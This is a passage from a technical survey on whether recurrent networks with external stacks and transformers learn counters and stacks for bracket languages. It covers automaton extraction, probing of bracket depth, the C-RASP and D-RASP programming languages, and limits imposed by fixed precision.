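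The linear controller reversed strings as intended, by pushing every symbol and then popping them all. In a variant where the output had to leave out some symbols, it pushed only the ones it needed. The LSTM pushed and popped by about the same amounts throughout, and adding a stack barely changed its accuracy on any of the tasks.

Even a controller with no other memory may not use the stack as a stack. On the bracket task, the linear controller never popped. It used the top of the stack as a small general-purpose memory, which raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A pushdown automaton extracted from that controller would only ever grow its stack and could not match brackets in general.

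Hao and colleagues blame the training data, in which few examples require full use of the stack. In the bracket data, 43.8% of opening brackets closed immediately, and no training string was longer than about 20 symbols. The LSTM reached 100% on such strings without a stack, so using a stack could hardly reduce the error further.

DuSell and Chiang made the stack more useful by training on strings of 40 to 80 symbols and limiting the LSTM to 20 units, a size they chose because such an LSTM could not fully learn marked palindromes without a stack. On Dyck-2, the LSTM's predictions quickly approached the best possible with every kind of stack they tried, and were worse without one. They suggest that Dyck-2 is easy for these networks because using the stack helps at every step. In their experiments with counting languages, Joulin and Mikolov limited the controller further by removing its recurrent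 connections.

Better accuracy with a stack shows that the stack is useful, but not that the controller uses it to match symbols. Replacing the stack's contents partway through a string would test this directly. After `([`, for example, the experimenter could swap in the stack from a run on `[(`, leaving the controller's state unchanged. If the network relies on the stack, it should now predict `)` before `]`. If its predictions don't change, the controller must be storing the order of the brackets.

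### How much of the result is built in

One objection is that the extraction yields a pushdown automaton because the designers built one in. They supply the stack and restrict the controller to pushing and popping, and the extraction rounds whatever the controller does to one of three actions. The same procedure would also produce a pushdown automaton from an untrained network with random weights, though not a useful one. Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández present this built-in structure as an advantage, describing their automaton as "intentionally constructed by design".

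The design determines only the type of machine. Consider a machine with two control states that reads two kinds of symbol and can push either one or pop. Training has to set a next state and an action for each combination of control state, input symbol and top symbol (or empty stack). Even excluding those that pop an empty stack, there are about 430 million possible transition tables, and very few of them recognise balanced brackets. Training can also fail to find a correct one, as it did in Sun and colleagues' first attempts at palindromes and for the linear controller that never popped.

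Training can also produce a more complicated machine than a designer would choose. The simplest palindrome machine that Sun and colleagues knew of has three states: one for pushing, one for popping and a trap. The extracted machine has seven, and while pushing, it moves among four of them in a complicated pattern that the task doesn't require. This is good evidence that the network learned its control states rather than simply inheriting them from the design.

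The reply is weaker when the designers supply more than the stack. Sun and colleagues gave no hints about the control states for 1^n 0^n, so the network learned those transitions from labelled strings. For palindromes, they specified when the network should enter the trap state, then made that state inescapable by hand. Mali and colleagues wrote transitions directly into the weights, so extracting those transitions after training would show only that training had preserved them.

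When researchers recover a grammar from a growing sequence of finite automata, its unlimited recursion may come entirely from the extraction method. An external stack removes this doubt because the network itself has a stack that can keep growing, and researchers can observe each push and pop. But extracting a correct pushdown automaton from such a network is not evidence that networks without an external stack, such as a plain LSTM trained on Dyck-2, develop a stack of their own.

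## Counters and stacks in transformers

The recurrent networks described so far update a state after each symbol, so they can carry a count or a stack along the string. A transformer has no such state, so it has to work out the number of open brackets afresh at every position. At each position, each of its layers takes a weighted average of information from across the string, a step known as attention, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. In the transformers discussed here, the average at each position covers only the string up to that point. The Dyck-1 grammar that da Silva and Yovine recovered from a transformer describes only some of its outputs and does not explain how a transformer could count.

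### Counting with averages

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1. If they are all equal, attention computes a plain average, which gives the share of each symbol in the string so far. The share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is the depth divided by the length. Transformers often also have a start token in front of the string, which adds 1 to the length. On `(())` this gives:

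| Read so far | Opening | Closing | Start token | Opening minus closing | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `(` | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `((` | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| `(()` | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| `(())` | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the difference by the start token's share gives the depth. Without a start token, `(` and `((` would look the same, since both contain only opening brackets. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that equal weights would then make any string indistinguishable from the same string written twice.

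To check whether a string is balanced, the network has to test whether the difference is zero. But after n symbols, one unmatched bracket makes that difference only 1/(n+1), which is 0.1 after 9 symbols and 0.001 after 999. A feed-forward network that can tell 0.1 from zero may not be able to tell 0.001 from zero. In an LSTM's counting cell, an unmatched bracket adds about 1 at any length.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, solve this with layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales the values at each position to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They store each value v as the pair (−v, v), whose mean is already 0. If a position held only one such pair, layer normalisation would turn (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1) and leave (0, 0) unchanged. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical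 constant of 0.00001, (−0.001, 0.001) would become about (−0.3, 0.3), and the result would keep shrinking as strings got longer.

A transformer's count can drift too. If attention gives each opening bracket 1% more weight than each closing one, 100 balanced pairs look like one unmatched opening bracket. An LSTM that adds 1.01 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one would make the same error.

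### What a decodable depth shows

Tiwari and colleagues looked for bracket depth inside small transformers with one layer and four attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. They trained the transformers to predict which symbols may come next in Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They then trained a separate decoder, or probe, for each kind of bracket to predict its depth from the layer's output after each symbol. The probes ranged from linear ones to networks with six layers. Their data came from 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with a fifth held out for validation.

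Even the linear probes recovered the depth with high accuracy. When the researchers replaced the depths with random labels, accuracy fell to about chance, so the probes hadn't simply memorised their data. The probes also worked on a transformer whose weights came from a known Dyck-1 program instead of training. (A tool called Tracr converts such programs into weights.)

Accuracy was higher for the Shuffle languages than for Dyck-1, and rose with the number of bracket kinds. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this is because the depth of each kind changes less often. There may also be fewer depths to tell apart. A Dyck-1 string of 50 symbols can be 25 brackets deep, but a Shuffle string of the same length with six kinds of bracket in equal numbers has only about four pairs of each.

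Each depth is a single number that a linear probe can find from the averages in the table, although Tiwari and colleagues call what they found stack-like. Let s be the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets, and let r be the start token's share. The probe gives each possible depth k the score ks − k²r/2 and picks the highest. If the true depth after n brackets is d, the score equals (kd − k²/2)/(n+1), which is highest at k = d for every n. After `(()`, for example, depths 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 1/8 and 0. In a transformer without a start token, information about the position could replace r.

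The result isn't evidence of a counter machine either, because a counter machine computes each count from the previous one. A one-layer transformer computes its averages at each position from the input symbols, so the layer's output after a symbol affects only the prediction made there. If an experimenter changed the depth in the output after the 20th symbol, no later prediction would change, whereas an LSTM that relied on a counting cell would carry the change forward. The prediction depends only on whether the depth is zero, so the network doesn't need to distinguish depth 7 from depth 8.

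The probes therefore show that the transformer computes a count, but not that it maintains a counter or a stack. Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that the depth they decode affects the network's output. Evidence of a stack would have to come from a language such as Dyck-2, where the order of the open brackets matters.

### Counting programs

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, in 2021. Yang and Chiang's C-RASP is a version built around counting. Each line of a C-RASP program computes either a whole number or a yes-or-no answer at every position. It can check which symbol is there, combine or compare earlier results, or count the positions so far at which an earlier line gave "yes". This is their Dyck-1 program on `())(`:

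| Line | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Is line 2 greater than line 1? | no | no | yes | no |
| 4. Number of "yes" answers in line 3 so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is line 4 zero? | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6. Are lines 1 and 2 equal? | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7. Are lines 5 and 6 both "yes"? | no | yes | no | no |

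The last answer in line 7 is "no", so the program rejects the string. Line 4 counts the results of comparing other counts, so the program has two levels of counting. Yang and Chiang prove that a transformer can run any C-RASP program on strings of any length, with at most one layer per level. One layer was enough for the transformers that Tiwari and colleagues trained because they were given only correct strings, in which line 3 is never "yes".

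C-RASP can also express a^n b^n c^n. But Yang and Chiang suspect that it cannot express Dyck-2, or even the language of strings that contain two a's in a row, which a three-state DFA recognises. C-RASP compares counts easily but, unlike counter machines, seems to lack general control states.

#### From a program to a counter automaton

In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, however, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly translate programs from two fragments of C-RASP into reversal-bounded counter automata, in which each counter can switch between rising and falling only a fixed number of times. The usual counter for a^n b^n stays within such a limit, but the one for Dyck-1 doesn't.

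The first fragment, C-RASP+, can add counts but not subtract them, and can compare them only with constants. The automaton has a counter for each sum and a 0-or-1 counter for each yes-or-no condition. The sums never decrease, so each comparison with a constant can change its result at most twice, which limits the reversals. The second fragment, C-RASP1, allows subtraction but only one level of counting. The automaton can make the comparisons at the end of the string, so they add only a few reversals.

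The Dyck-1 program fits neither fragment. Line 3 compares two growing counts, which C-RASP+ doesn't allow, and line 4 adds a second level of counting, which C-RASP1 doesn't allow. A similar program for a^n b^n wouldn't fit in either fragment, but its two checks would fit separately. C-RASP+ can check that no a follows a b, and C-RASP1 can check that the numbers of a's and b's are equal, so one could run the two automata side by side.

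Zetzsche and colleagues also use the translation to study how long the training strings must be to single out one program. If two programs of limited size in either fragment define different languages, they disagree on some string no longer than a computable limit. An experimenter who knew that a network computed such a program could therefore identify its language with a finite number of membership queries, although the length of the strings needed can grow exponentially with the size of the program. No computable limit exists for C-RASP as a whole.

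#### From weights to a program

The translation starts from a program, and extracting one from a trained network's weights is a separate problem. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) address it in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrite the transformer as a program in D-RASP, another version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, but the program has a line for every path through the network. They then remove every part that has little effect on the network's predictions, and replace the remaining matrices with simple ones where possible. For a transformer with four layers and four heads that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3.

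One of their test languages has a single kind of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. The extracted program has four lines. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens with equal weights, as in the table for `(())`, and then applies three rules:

- An opening bracket may follow if the difference is less than four times the start token's share, which means that the depth is below 4.
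- A closing bracket may follow if the difference is above zero.
- The string may end if the difference is zero.

A DFA with five states and a sink can recognise this language, but the network counts instead. The depth limit appears only as the number 4 in the program's first rule. For maximum depths of 2 and 12, the attention gave opening and closing brackets different weights, which made the rest of the program more complicated. The method failed for a maximum depth of 3 because the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work.

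Huang and colleagues remove parts of the network, which provides better evidence about its mechanism than a probe does. They also compare the extracted program with the network's own predictions rather than with the intended language. But they count an extraction as successful if the program and network agree on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols. Such a program could still miss a systematic mistake that the network makes on rare strings, such as the most deeply nested ones.

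The method succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which the networks generalised to longer strings, and for none of the 3 on which they did not. It is therefore least useful for networks that have learned something other than the intended rule. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP is equivalent to C-RASP if the program ignores positions, rounds its results and uses only certain weights. In principle, one could therefore convert a trained transformer's weights into a program and then into a counter automaton, but neither paper does this.

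### What fixed precision rules out

Averaging over n symbols requires weights of about 1/n, which a computer with fixed precision rounds to zero once n is large enough. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) prove that fixed-precision transformers with no information about positions except their order recognise exactly the languages of partially ordered DFAs. These automata never return to a state after leaving it. According to Zetzsche and colleagues, C-RASP+ recognises the same languages, so the counter automata they derive from it recognise only regular languages.

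This rules out unbounded counting and also much simpler languages. For example, no fixed-precision transformer of this kind can recognise brackets with a maximum depth of 1, such as `()()()`, at every length, because the DFA for that language has to alternate between two states. A fixed-precision transformer can recognise a^n b^n with any cap on n, because the DFA for that language never returns to an earlier state.

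Li and Cotterell trained transformers and LSTMs to classify strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the accuracy over 15 runs:

| Language | Transformer: best | Transformer: mean | LSTM: best | LSTM: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counter language | 83.3% | 53.6% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Parity (whether a count is odd or even) | 52.1% | 50.6% | 100% | 100% |
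| Brackets, depth up to 2 | 83.4% | 64.2% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Brackets, depth up to 1 | 87.7% | 71.5% | 100% | 88.8% |

The best transformer reached 100% on each of five languages that partially ordered DFAs recognise. The results match the theorem, but precision can't be the direct cause of the failures. Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers, and they note that their strings were short enough for attention to cover every earlier position without rounding to zero. Near one half, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000003 apart, so one unmatched bracket could still be detected from the shares of opening and closing brackets after 30 million symbols. In bfloat16, rounding could hide it after about 500. The transformers must have failed because training didn't find the right weights.

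Other training setups do better. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on bracket languages of limited depth, and these generalised from 50 symbols to 150. The transformers had position encodings, which tell the network where each symbol is, and received feedback at every symbol instead of once per string. They were also tested on shorter strings, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

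### Stack contents without a stack-like pattern

Researchers have looked for a stack in the attention weights of transformers trained on brackets of several kinds. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues reported in 2020 that some attention heads focus on the last unmatched opening bracket, which would be at the top of a stack. To test how typical this is, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on brackets of two kinds, with a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 symbols per string. On new strings of similar length, all the transformers predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time.

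Most of the trained transformers did not have the stack-like attention pattern, and different random starting weights led to different patterns. Wen and colleagues measured the difference between two patterns by summing the squared differences between their attention weights. On one 16-symbol prefix, the average difference across 40 sets of starting weights was 2.27 without position encodings and 2.20 with them, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

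Wen and colleagues' theory explains why so many attention patterns work. It covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair of brackets should not affect later predictions, so the two brackets' contributions to the attention output have to cancel. Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this cancellation is necessary for optimal prediction at every length, and that a suitable network with it can predict optimally. Many attention patterns meet this requirement, including one with equal weights everywhere.

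It may seem surprising that equal weights can preserve the order of the brackets. They can because the first layer has already labelled each bracket with its depth. Suppose each opening bracket adds 1 to an entry for its kind and level, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1 from the same entry:

| Prefix | Contributions | Left after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| `([()` | +round 1, +square 2, +round 3, −round 3 | round at level 1, square at level 2 |
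| `[(()` | +square 1, +round 2, +round 3, −round 3 | square at level 1, round at level 2 |

With a start token, attention divides each remaining entry by 5. The layer's output contains the whole stack, much like the slots in the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues constructed, but the attention weights alone show no sign of a stack.

The attention patterns in the experiments may have varied partly because the networks had learned the rule imperfectly, but the theorem shows that even exact solutions can have very different patterns. The networks were much less accurate on prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols. In networks with a fixed first layer of the kind in the theorem, accuracy at those lengths tended to be worse when matched pairs cancelled less well. Training these networks to give the same predictions with and without extra balanced brackets in front improved both the cancellation and the accuracy.

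Inspecting a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that two large transformers can share any given matrix and still compute different functions. Researchers looking for a stack in a transformer therefore have to follow the bracket information through all the layers, or change it and measure the effect on the predictions.
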